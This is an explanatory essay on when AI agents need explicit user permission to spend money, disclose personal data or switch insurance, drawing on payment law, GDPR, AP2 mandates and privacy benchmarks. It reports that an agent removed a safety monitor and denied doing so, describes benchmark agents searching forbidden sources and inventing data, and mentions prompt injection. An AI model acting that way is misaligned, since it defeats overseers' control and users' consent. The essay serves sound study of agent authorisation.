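| Instruction | What it fairly implies | What still needs explicit authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep the kitchen stocked" | Ordering the usual coffee, if the agent is sure enough | Nothing, for this order |
| "Book me a hotel" | Giving the hotel the user's name and dates | Sending the passport number |
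| "Find me cheaper car insurance" | Comparing policies | Switching |
| "See if this service is any good" | Reading reviews and the terms | Accepting the terms and the later charge |

Without the instruction about the kitchen, the agent should ask even about the coffee, which it is 93% sure the user wants. But it can ask once for a standing rule, such as permission to order this coffee every month for up to $20. Asking then costs the user 50 cents once instead of $6 a year.

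The weakest part of the rule is its limit on what an instruction covers. A company could read "keep the kitchen stocked" broadly enough to cover a $600 coffee machine. An agent should therefore require more confidence in its reading of an instruction when the stakes are higher, and should treat an unusual purchase as a sign that the reading is wrong. For the protected actions, even a confident reading of a vague instruction doesn't replace permission.

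The rule must also cover urgent cases in which the agent can't reach the user, such as a booking cancelled at 2 a.m. The American Law Institute's 1958 account of agency law covered unforeseen situations in which a human agent could not practicably reach the principal. The agent could do what they reasonably believed necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the interests in their care. An AI agent could have a similar exception, limited to protecting something the user already has. Without that limit, it could treat an expiring discount as an emergency. It should also choose the step that commits the user least, such as holding a refundable seat, and tell them straight away. Better still, the user can authorise rebooking in advance, up to a set price, so that the agent needs no exception.

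### What developers tell their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to use judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that comes closest to the view that no degree of confidence replaces permission. According to the passage, a model that follows instructions only literally wastes its abilities, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines their agency. A model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

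The rule on side effects also changed between the August and October versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report. A model now needs explicit and specific permission for a side effect that burdens the user well beyond what the request naturally implies, or that harms other people beyond what social norms accept. Users can now explicitly lift the principle on side effects, which the August version put at the highest level, where no instruction could override it.

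Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus model found no practical difference. The change fits the permission view when the burden falls on the user, since a user who explicitly lifts the rule has given permission. It is harder to defend when the harm falls on other people, who haven't agreed to anything, although other parts of the Spec still tell models to minimise harm.

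The Spec also has a new section on using memory and other context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank, and that a model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. Stating an assumption is quite different from asking, because an agent that switches the insurance and says "I assumed you could afford the higher excess" still has no permission.

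In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. In another, which 日本時事新聞 describes, a user once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now asks it to order a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding, because placing the order without asking would ignore the earlier request and refusing would apply it too strictly.

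Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are too obvious to show what a model should do in difficult cases. The bill payments fit this criticism because changed bank details are a common sign of fraud, so an agent following the threshold formula would also ask. A harder example would involve a serious action, no sign of trouble, and an agent almost certain that the user would say yes.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining reasons than on rules. Under it, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and respect people's right to make their own decisions. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working without waiting for a person, such as making its choices clear and reversible. But pausing for confirmation is usually most worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.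 Claude's decision to ask therefore depends mostly on weighing the delay against the possible harm.

The constitution also tells Claude not to take high-stakes autonomous actions that the people it works for have prohibited, or would prohibit if asked. Claude should therefore not take such an action if it predicts they would say no. Relying on a guess is sensible here, because stopping leaves the decision with the user. The rule doesn't settle whether Claude may go ahead when it predicts they would say yes.

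Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models puts human control ahead of finishing a task. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), in THE Journal, reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under such a code, an agent that needs approval and can't get it should leave the task unfinished. Microsoft was not yet using the draft for training in September, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

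A model won't necessarily follow written guidance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. A week earlier, the company had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Software that the model can't edit should therefore keep the ledger and block a protected action unless it finds a matching authorisation.

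## Spending the user's money

A permission ledger works well for purchases because software can compare a price with a limit without guessing what the user wants. The user sets the limit in advance, and the agent's guesses matter only within it. But an amount alone is a weak limit, and a purchase can meet every limit and still be something the user didn't want.

### The parts of a spending limit

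A complete rule for the monthly coffee might have six parts:

| Part | Limit for the coffee | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Each purchase | $20, including delivery and tax | Paying much more than usual |
| Period | One order in any 25 days | Ordering twice |
| Total | 12 orders or $240 | Small orders adding up |
| Seller | The usual shop | Buying from a fake or unreliable shop |
| Goods | This brand and size | Buying a substitute the user dislikes |
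| Expiry | One year | Ordering after the user has lost interest |

A limit of one order per calendar month would allow orders on both 31 January and 1 February. Requiring at least 30 days between orders would prevent that, but it would also block an order on 1 March if the last one was on 1 February.

The limit for each purchase should be the usual price plus a small margin. If coffee usually costs $18, a limit of $20 lets the agent accept a rise of about 11% without asking. The margin should be added to the price the user approved, not the last price paid. If the agent could always pay 10% more than last time, twelve monthly rises could raise the price from $18 to about $56 without the agent asking.

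The total spending limit should depend on what the user can afford to lose, because a faulty or deceived agent might spend all of it. The agent also has to judge whether the user wants a purchase, even when it is under the limit, because a rule that allows $150 a month for groceries would also allow thirty jars of pickles.

### Split and repeated purchases

Suppose an agent may spend up to $50 on each purchase, and the user's shopping list comes to $120. If the agent places three orders of $40, each one is within the limit. The agent may not be trying to evade the limit, since it could have just found that only small orders go through.

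An agent can also repeat an order by mistake. If a checkout page freezes after the agent has paid for the coffee, the agent may see no confirmation and order again. Each $18 order is under $20, so only the limit on the number of orders stops the second.

To catch split and repeated purchases, a running total must include each order as soon as the agent places it. A shop may not charge the card until days later, and the agent could meanwhile spend the same allowance on other orders. A refund should restore the allowance only when the money arrives. All of a user's agents and cards should share one total, since three agents with separate $100 limits can spend $300.

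### A higher price and a new brand

Suppose the price of the coffee rises by 40%, from $18 to $25.20. Under the rule above, the agent must ask. If the user has only told it to "keep the kitchen stocked", the instruction still covers the coffee, and the decision depends on the threshold.

The agent was 93% sure that the user wanted the coffee at $18. If it thinks four in five people who want it at $18 would also pay $25.20, its confidence falls to 74% (0.93 × 0.8). Since a mistaken order loses $5, ordering has an expected loss of $1.28, compared with $0.50 for asking. The agent could order without asking only if it were about 97% sure that someone who wants the coffee at $18 would also want it at $25.20, and it can't get that confidence from twelve purchases at the same price.

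Suppose the usual coffee has sold out and the shop offers another brand for $17. The order is within every limit on money and the seller is the same, so only the limit on goods stops it. If the shop doesn't take back opened coffee, a wrong guess costs $17 instead of $5, and the threshold rises from 90% to 97%. The agent has never seen the user buy this brand, and the user may have tried it years ago and hated it.

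The agent should therefore ask in both cases, and the user's answer can also widen the rule. If the user replies that any medium roast under $20 is fine, the agent can buy one without asking the next time the usual coffee sells out.

### Payment law already depends on the amount

EU law normally requires *strong customer authentication* for electronic payments. The payer must prove their identity in two different ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. A 2018 EU regulation lets banks skip this check for small payments. The Reserve Bank of India has a similar rule for recurring payments that a customer set up in advance.

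| Payment | Largest payment without a new check | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU, online | €30 | Since the last check, earlier payments total no more than €100, or number no more than five |
| EU, contactless | €50 | The same, but with a total of €150 |
| India, most recurring payments | 15,000 rupees | The customer authenticated when setting up the series, and receives notice at least 24 hours before each charge |
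| India, recurring insurance premiums, mutual fund investments and credit card bills | 100,000 rupees | The same |

The EU rule avoids the weakness of a per-purchase limit by also limiting the total or the number of payments. Another exemption covers recurring payments that the payer sets up, but only if the amount and the payee stay the same. Recurring payments for the coffee would therefore need a new check whenever the price changed.

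India's limits also depend on the kind of payment. An insurance premium can cost much more than a music subscription, but the customer has already chosen the policy, so paying the premium continues an existing commitment. This doesn't suggest that an agent could safely choose a new policy for the same price. The advance notice and the customer's right to opt out come close to meeting Simmons's conditions for treating silence as consent.

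These laws show that not every small payment needs a strict check, but they don't show that an agent can guess what people want to buy for €30. The checks are mainly there to stop fraud. When a bank skips one, the customer doesn't have to prove who they are but must still have consented to the payment.

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires a seller to get a consumer's express consent to any payment on top of the price of the main product. If the seller instead infers consent from a default option that the consumer had to reject, such as a pre-ticked box for $12 travel insurance, the consumer can get that payment back.

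An agent could undermine this protection by ticking the box for the user. The seller would see the tick as express consent, even if the agent had only guessed that the user wanted the extra. An agent should therefore decline paid extras unless the user has asked for them or a standing rule covers them.

### What users can delegate

OpenAI's payment service for agents, ChatGPT Wallet, requires the user to approve every purchase. Users review the items and the total, choose a card, and approve the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). The agent can pay without seeing the user's card details, and the card keeps its existing protections for eligible disputes (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The service launched on 13 November for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro.

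OpenAI plans to loosen this. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that the company expects users to eventually delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time.

In October, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced "Agent Profiles" for people who shop through AI assistants. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that customers will be able to require approval for every purchase or let an agent buy on its own up to a limit they set. Customers should check whether that limit applies to each order or to all orders combined. Walmart will also keep agents' purchases separate from personal orders, which should make it harder to mistake an agent's choices for the customer's own.

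Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is "a faster checkout button, not an agent". This is too harsh for a complicated purchase, where most of the work is finding the right product, but fairer for something like coffee, where approving the purchase is nearly all the work left.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

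If an agent buys something while its user is asleep, the seller needs a way to know that the user allowed it. Google created an open standard for this purpose, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). The FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its login standards, is now taking over its development. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" as one of AP2's principles, which is close to the distinction between authorisation and an inferred preference.

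AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent *prompt injection*, in which an attacker tricks an agent with planted text. It therefore treats every AI model as a possible attacker and requires ordinary software, not a model, to check the user's permission. An attacker might still trick the agent into a bad purchase, but the loss should stay within the limits the user signed.

When the user is present, a purchase under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* works like this:

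1. The agent fills a basket, and the seller digitally signs the final checkout.
2. A screen that no AI model controls shows the purchase to the user, who approves it with a check such as a fingerprint.
3. The approval creates two signed mandates. The *checkout mandate* goes to the seller and covers the goods. The *payment mandate* goes to the companies that handle the payment and covers the amount, the payee and the card.
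4. The seller and the payment companies check the mandates, complete the purchase and return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a *hash* of the checkout, which is a short code that software calculates from the checkout's contents. If anyone changes the basket or the price afterwards, the code no longer matches.

Before an agent makes a purchase in the user's absence, the user sets conditions, such as buying a pair of shoes only once the price falls below $100. The agent must first repeat back what it thinks it should buy. The user then confirms this and signs *open* mandates containing the conditions. (Earlier AP2 documents called this grant an Intent Mandate.) When the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs *closed* mandates for that purchase and sends them with the open ones, so that the seller and payment companies can check that the purchase meets the conditions. A seller that isn't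 sure it can meet the user's request can require the user to come back and confirm.

The limits a user can sign include:

- a minimum and maximum for each payment;
- a total budget for repeated payments;
- how often the agent may pay, from daily to yearly or on demand, and how many times;
- which sellers, products and payment methods the agent may use;
- the earliest and latest payment dates.

Open mandates also specify the agent's digital key, so another agent can't use them. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.

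Most of the coffee rule fits this format, but some common wishes don't. The product limit uses a list of specific items, so it has no built-in way to allow "any medium roast". The budget covers the whole life of a mandate, so someone who wants to allow $150 a month for groceries would need a separate mandate for each month. Developers can add new kinds of limit, but if a seller's software doesn't recognise one, the seller must treat the purchase as failing the check.

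Anyone who sets these limits should also test which unit each one uses. AP2's documentation defines the maximum payment in whole cents, but its example for that limit is 100.50. It states no unit for the budget and gives 1000.00 as an example. A developer who confuses dollars with cents could set a limit a hundred times too high.

AP2's protection against repeated use is also limited. Unless the user has allowed repeated payments, an agent must not use an open mandate for a second purchase until it receives proof that the first one failed. The agent's own software is mainly responsible for enforcing this rule. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

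### What the record proves

In a dispute, software can check that the mandates and receipts match and that nobody has changed them. If they pass, these records are evidence of what the user and each company saw. A card network could compare the goods the user approved with the goods in the complaint. AP2 doesn't cover how to decide the dispute.

The record of the user's approval is also only as reliable as the process that produced it. In one version of AP2, the user signs with a digital credential from an outside issuer. In another, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after obtaining the user's consent. If the user of that second version later says they never saw the approval screen, the main evidence against them comes from the company whose agent made the purchase.

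Even a perfect record can't show that the agent understood the user. The agent writes the mandate based on what it infers the user wants, so the user may sign a document that contains the agent's guesses. For example, a user might sign a mandate for "running shoes, under $100" without noticing that the agent listed the wrong size.

Most purchases leave much less evidence than AP2 would provide. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes an agent that orders a shirt after the user told it to find one for under $30 but not to buy it. The shop recorded an order from the user's account, the payment service recorded the charge, and the agent's provider recorded the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The shop sees only a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks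 earlier.

A shop that required an AP2 mandate would probably have refused this order, because the user had signed nothing that allowed it. But if the agent still held a broad mandate for clothes under $30, it could have used that mandate, and the shop could not have known about the newer instruction. Fortune therefore proposes turning each request into limits that every company involved can check, such as searching for 15 minutes and buying nothing. The user would approve these limits before the agent starts.

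The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct the US standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. Fortune points out that the bill would not expressly require records that connect every step from the request to the charge.

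### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

In Wagman's example, an agent has a $5,000 budget to book a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It was allowed to spend the money, and the companies delivered what it ordered, so the usual complaints about fraud or missing goods don't apply.

When an agent's purchase goes wrong, the loss could fall on the user, the agent's developer, the seller, the platform that ranked the options, or the payment company. Wagman says that no rule currently decides among them, and suggests asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Card networks set a precedent during the move to chip cards, when they made whichever party hadn't adopted the new technology pay for certain kinds of fraud. Under Wagman's approach, the developer might pay if the agent books the wrong weekend, but the user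 might pay if they gave the agent the wrong date.

Existing US law offers more guidance than Wagman suggests, but it was written for people who share their cards with other people. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and many bank transfers, treats a transfer as unauthorised only if someone without actual authority made it and the consumer received no benefit. Under the official commentary, a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker who then exceeds their authority is fully liable until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

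If courts apply that reasoning to agents, the user might have to pay for the shirt even though they said not to buy it. Courts might not apply it, because an AI agent isn't a "person", although the company that runs it could be. Until this is settled, a user who stops trusting an agent should both disconnect it and tell the bank.

US law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. That limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had *apparent authority*, meaning the cardholder's own conduct gave others good reason to believe that person was allowed to use it. A shop might argue that a user gave an agent apparent authority by saving a card and connecting the agent to the account.

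The user may also owe the seller money. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the software's actions.

Consumers in the EU have more ways to get their money back. They can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the postage. This right wouldn't help with the holiday, because it doesn't cover flights or hotel bookings for particular dates. EU law also allows a refund of some payments that the customer authorised without knowing the exact amount, if the seller charged more than the customer could reasonably have expected. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the customer's previous spending pattern, so past behaviour can help a customer recover money even when it wouldn't have authorised the payment.

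Banks are unlikely to volunteer to pay for an AI agent's mistaken purchases. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, head of the identity-checking company Nametag, says banks see a purchase by an authorised agent as the customer's responsibility. According to the article, American Express is the only credit card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. Painter's company could gain from stricter identity checks, but his account of the banks' position fits the commentary on Regulation E.

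Kiplinger also reports Painter's advice to give an agent a separate bank account with a small balance and to turn on alerts for each transaction. The balance then sets a limit on total spending that the agent can't change, provided the account has no overdraft and doesn't refill automatically. However, a debit card usually gives the user weaker rights in a dispute than a credit card. A separate account therefore makes most sense for small, routine purchases, and a credit card for something like the holiday, with the user approving each booking.

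## Disclosing sensitive data

A separate bank account limits how much an agent can spend, but nothing similar limits how much it can disclose. Sending a passport number doesn't use it up, so an agent can send it to fifty companies as easily as to one, and the user can't take it back from any of them. If someone misuses the number years later, the user may never find out which company it came from.

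The expected harm also depends on who receives the data. Suppose misuse of a passport number costs a user $5,000 on average, and follows one in 10,000 disclosures to established hotels but one in 50 disclosures to unknown websites. The expected loss per disclosure is then 50 cents for a hotel and $100 for an unknown website.

If asking the user costs 50 cents, the agent may send the number to the hotel under the threshold formula, no matter how unsure it is that the user agrees. Few users would accept that, because people can object to a disclosure even if it never leads to fraud. The agent therefore needs a way to judge whether a disclosure is proper, in addition to an estimate of what misuse would cost.

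### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed such a test in 2004. Under her theory of *contextual integrity*, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, list what the test takes into account:

- the sender, the recipient and the person the information is about;
- the type of information;
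- the *transmission principle*, meaning the terms on which the information passes from one to the other, such as confidentiality.

For example, a patient tells a doctor about a symptom in confidence. The doctor may tell a specialist who is treating the patient, but not the patient's employer.

An agent has to judge each piece of data separately for each recipient. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uses several tools for one medical task, where the symptom belongs in the clinic's records but not in the payment system. A list of sensitive data types can't make this distinction, and permission to send data to one recipient doesn't cover the next.

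An agent can also disclose information without typing it. Roh and colleagues had agents based on older OpenAI models shop on Amazon and eBay for users whose messages contained irrelevant personal facts. The agents revealed these facts about five times as often through actions such as clicking and scrolling as through typing. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looking for glucose test strips clicks on a "Recently Divorced" filter. A rule that covers only forms would miss such disclosures. Removing the irrelevant facts before the agent started also improved task success by up to 17.9%.

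Norms about sharing data differ between cultures and between people, and some new services have no settled norms. Even a clear norm shows only what people generally accept, not what a particular user wants. An agent can therefore use norms to rule out a disclosure, but it still needs the user's permission to send sensitive data.

### Predicting what a user would share

Asking for permission every time would be tiresome, so researchers have tried to predict the answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant of the future. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data. A question might describe a request to retrieve last year's tax filing and name the tool and the data it wanted. People had four options:

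- always share the data;
- share it now, but decide again next time;
- refuse now, but decide again next time;
- never share it.

A quarter of the questions included data the task didn't need. All of them included a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

The researchers then predicted people's answers by combining two methods. They gave a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, some of each person's other answers, along with their age group, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy. A second program found people who had given similar answers and predicted that the person would answer as they did. The language model received that program's most confident predictions as extra examples.

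| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all requests tested | 85.1% |
| Correct predictions at high confidence | 94.4%, but for only 25.9% of requests |
| Refused data that the model would have shared | 15.2% |
| Permitted data that the model would have withheld | 14.8% |

Always predicting "share" would have been right 69% of the time, because people gave permission in 5,244 of the 7,563 test answers. The model was right 66.9% of the time when it had none of the person's earlier answers, and 77.7% of the time when it had their answers about one to four earlier requests.

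The two kinds of error were about equally common, but wrongly sharing data is usually worse because nobody can undo it, while wrongly withholding data only makes the user answer a question or wait. When the model predicted "share", it was wrong 7.2% of the time. If each question costs the user 50 cents, sharing without asking at that error rate makes sense only if an unwanted disclosure costs the user less than about $7 on average.

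Wu and colleagues suggest acting only on high-confidence predictions and leaving the other decisions to the user. At the 94.4% level, the user would still decide about three-quarters of requests. The researchers also suggest setting separate confidence thresholds for different users or areas of life, and not predicting answers about data on which people disagree widely, such as passport documents.

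The accuracy figures leave out everyone who wanted to decide again next time, because the test used only "always" and "never" answers. When a task needed the data, those two answers averaged only about 45% of the total. For travel questions that involved fetching documents such as passport scans from online storage, 56% of answers were to share now but decide again next time, and only 18% were "always", so the right prediction for most of these people is that they want the agent to ask.

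People's own answers can also be mistaken. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed certain data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A model that learns from these answers will learn to share unnecessary data too.

### OpenAI's rules for sensitive data

OpenAI's *Computer use* guide requires specific consent before an agent sends sensitive data, which it defines broadly to include contact details, medical and financial information, government identifiers, passwords, precise location and browsing history. Three of the guide's rules are directly relevant to inferred preferences.

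Typing sensitive data into a form counts as transmitting it, since a website can record what someone types before they press "submit". Opening a web address that contains the data also counts. The agent must ask before doing either.

**The agent must never infer, guess or make up sensitive data.** It may use only values that the user has provided or explicitly authorised. If the agent finds what looks like a passport number in an old email, it shouldn't assume that the number is the user's or that it has permission to use the number.

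**When an agent asks for confirmation, it must name the data, the recipient and the purpose.** For example, it should ask "May I give the Hotel Miramar your passport number so that it can register you?" rather than "May I continue with your booking?"

An agent may disclose sensitive data without asking first if the user's first request gives narrow, specific permission, but text on a web page never counts as permission. If a form is marked "passport number required", the user still hasn't agreed to share the number.

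Because the definition covers phone numbers and email addresses, an agent that follows these rules needs permission for almost every booking. To limit interruptions, the guide lets the agent combine several imminent, well-defined steps in one confirmation. For example, the agent could ask once for permission to send the user's name, phone number and email address to a hotel.

*Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fill in a feedback form about a colleague and permits it to submit the form, but doesn't supply a required comment. The agent asks for the comment, enters the user's exact words and submits the form without asking again, because it already has permission.

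### How often agents disclose too much

In tests published in 2026, agents often disclosed more than a task needed even though nobody was attacking them. Fu and Fu (2026), in *ArguShield*, gave four Chinese models 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. They had labelled each piece of data in advance as something the agent should send, ask about or withhold. The agents completed 96% of the tasks but also sent about 80% of the data they should have asked about or withheld.

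Agents often disclose sensitive data by filling in optional fields. In *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 300 tasks in imitation phone apps, including a hotel-booking app that handled passport data. The most persistent failure was filling in optional personal details. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 82.8% of the tasks, the most of any model, but only 47.2% while also meeting the researchers' privacy standard.

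Agents also put private facts into notes and messages. Hu and colleagues tested nine agents, which scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing tasks that involved private data. But the agents included 51% of the private facts they should have left out of support tickets, and 35% of those they should have left out of messages handing work to another team.

A form may also ask for something the user hasn't supplied. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when the answer is in a source they can reach but have no permission to use, such as an account page. The websites also encouraged agents to add optional details. Many agents searched the forbidden sources and submitted other private information they found there. In the tasks they completed, they disclosed an average of 38.6% of the details the researchers were checking for about other people, such as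 family members and travelling companions. In a job application, three models instead invented an email address every time.

These rates depend heavily on the model and on how researchers choose the tasks. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on everyday requests and found that they leaked in 67.9% of cases on average. The study selected scenarios that had made other models leak, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. The differences between agents are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both completed most of the tasks.

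Simply telling an agent to protect privacy can make it less useful. In Fu and Fu's tests, a privacy instruction cut improper disclosures to 8% or less, but the models then completed only 48% to 87% of the tasks. Goel and Gurevych had more success telling agents to name the recipient, and what is appropriate for that recipient, before writing anything. Across three models, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of attempted cases, and successful completion rose from 63% to 86%. This may be because a general warning makes an agent withhold information the recipient needs, while thinking about the recipient helps it decide what to include.

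Software can also screen data before the agent sends it. Fu and Fu's program checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it and whether this recipient should have it. It then sends the value, holds it until the user approves, or removes it. These checks reduced improper disclosures to 9% on ordinary tasks and 6% on high-risk ones. Task completion stayed at 97%, assuming the user approves every value the task needs.

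### What the law accepts as consent

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must give it through a statement or a clear affirmative act. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count. The EU's highest court applied this rule to a pre-ticked cookie box in its 2019 *Planet49* judgment. A company that relies on consent must be able to show that the person gave it, and must make withdrawing it as easy as giving it.

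The GDPR has no rule on whether software can consent for someone. A user who told the agent to accept a particular use of their data has at least made a statement that the company could point to, but an agent's prediction that the user would agree is not a statement or an act by the user. As with paid extras, the company can't tell from a ticked box that the agent was guessing.

Companies don't always need consent to use personal data. A hotel, for example, may use a guest's data if it needs to do so to carry out the booking or meet a legal duty. But the hotel's right to use the data doesn't mean the user has authorised the agent to send it.

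The GDPR has stricter rules for *special categories* of data:

- racial or ethnic origin;
- political opinions;
- religious or philosophical beliefs;
- trade union membership;
- genetic data;
- biometric data used to identify someone;
- health;
- sex life or sexual orientation.

A company generally may not use data in the special categories unless the person explicitly consents or another exception applies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says explicit consent requires an express statement, such as a signed document or a completed electronic form. Passport numbers aren't in the special categories, so an agent that protected only those categories would fail to protect something many users consider sensitive.

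Information can fall into a special category even if it reveals the sensitive fact only indirectly. In 2022, the EU's highest court considered a Lithuanian law that required some officials' declarations of interests to be published online. It held that naming an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules applied. In its 2024 *Lindenapotheke* judgment, the court held that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer may be buying it for someone else.

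These judgments matter for agents because they infer things about users as part of their work. If an agent infers from a user's purchases that the user has diabetes and stores this in memory, the company behind the agent is probably handling health data, although the user never mentioned an illness. Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) expressly covers health information that a company infers from other data.

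An agent can also let a recipient make such an inference. In an example from *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026), a user asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the hospital's name and address to a weather service, which needs only the city. Li and Xu's software replaces both with "New York, NY", so the user gets the same forecast without suggesting to the service that they have cancer.

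### Three recipients for one passport number

Suppose an agent has access to the user's passport number, and the user has asked it to arrange a hotel stay. Three recipients might ask for the number:

| Recipient | Does it need the number? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel the user has booked | Possibly, to register the guest | Ask, unless the user has already approved this use |
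| A site that compares hotel prices | No | Withhold the number without asking |
| A form from an unknown source | The agent can't tell | Leave the field blank and ask the user about the form |

Many countries require hotels to record details from guests' identity documents. Spanish hotels, for example, must record the document's number, but Spain's data-protection authority said in 2025 that they may not demand a copy. An agent with permission to send the number should therefore not attach a passport scan. It should also check that the request is genuine, because fraudsters sometimes pose as hotels and write to guests about real bookings. The safest way to check is to contact the hotel using the details in the original booking.

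The agent should then tell the user which hotel would receive the passport number and why, and mention any alternative, such as showing the passport at the front desk. If the user is travelling with a friend, the user's permission covers only their own number, so the friend must also agree before the agent discloses the friend's number.

The price comparison site needs only the destination, the dates and the number of guests. The agent shouldn't send the passport number, even if it is nearly certain that the user wouldn't mind. It shouldn't ask whether to send it either, because asking would suggest that the site needs it, and participants in Wu and colleagues' study usually shared data that they wrongly thought a task needed.

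**The unknown form.** The agent shouldn't search the user's files for the number or invent one. It should stop when it first needs a source that the user hasn't allowed it to use. Asking for approval just before submitting the form would be too late because, as Cheong and colleagues point out, the agent has by then opened the private sources and filled in the form, and the user sees something that looks finished.

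Automatic checks may not help here. Cheong and colleagues designed one that removes unauthorised data just before an agent submits a form, and it eliminated over 96% of unauthorised disclosures in their tests. But it keeps the data in required fields so that the agent can still complete the task. A dishonest website could therefore collect a passport number by marking that field as required.

OpenAI's rule for confirmations is more useful in this case. The agent can't ask for permission to send the number until it can name the recipient and the purpose, so it should first ask whether the user recognises the form and knows who runs it. If the user doesn't know, the agent should leave the form unsent.

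## Changing insurance and accepting legal terms

When someone changes insurer or accepts a company's terms, the harm from a bad choice may not appear for months or years. A driver might not learn what a policy excludes until after a crash, or a customer what an arbitration clause means until they want to sue. Until then, a bad choice looks the same as a good one, so the lack of complaints after an agent has switched a user's insurance five times is weak evidence that the switches were good.

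### What a price comparison misses

Two policies with different prices may also differ in ways that a price comparison doesn't show:

- Exclusions are losses the insurer won't pay for. Many car policies exclude accidents that happen while the driver is delivering food for money.
- The excess can depend on the driver or the type of claim. A policy with a $500 excess might charge $1,500 if a driver under 25 has the accident.
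- A network is the set of doctors, hospitals or garages whose bills the insurer pays on normal terms. A cheaper health plan may leave out the user's own doctor.
- A gap in cover opens if the old policy ends before the new one begins. If an agent cancels first and the new insurer then rejects the application, the user may be driving uninsured without knowing it.
- An application contains statements that the user vouches for, such as yearly mileage, past accidents and where the car is parked overnight.

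An agent can cause a loss by guessing at the statements it gives an insurer. Suppose it estimates from location data that a British user drives 6,000 miles a year, when the true figure is 12,000. The insurer charges £900 but would have charged £1,200 for the higher mileage. Under the UK's Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, if the mistake was careless, the insurer may pay only 75% of a claim, so the user loses £5,000 of a £20,000 claim. If the user knew the answer was wrong or didn't care whether it was right, the insurer can refuse every claim. An insurer could argue that a user who lets software guess the answers doesn't care whether they are right. An agent should therefore have the user check each statement, even if it has permission to switch insurers.

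As with subscriptions, staying with an insurer is weak evidence that the user likes the policy. Liu and Zou note in *Little Learning, Large Inertia* that, according to earlier research, customers fail to reconsider because of inattention, the trouble of searching and switching, and a tendency to keep the default.

### What the $240 saving is worth

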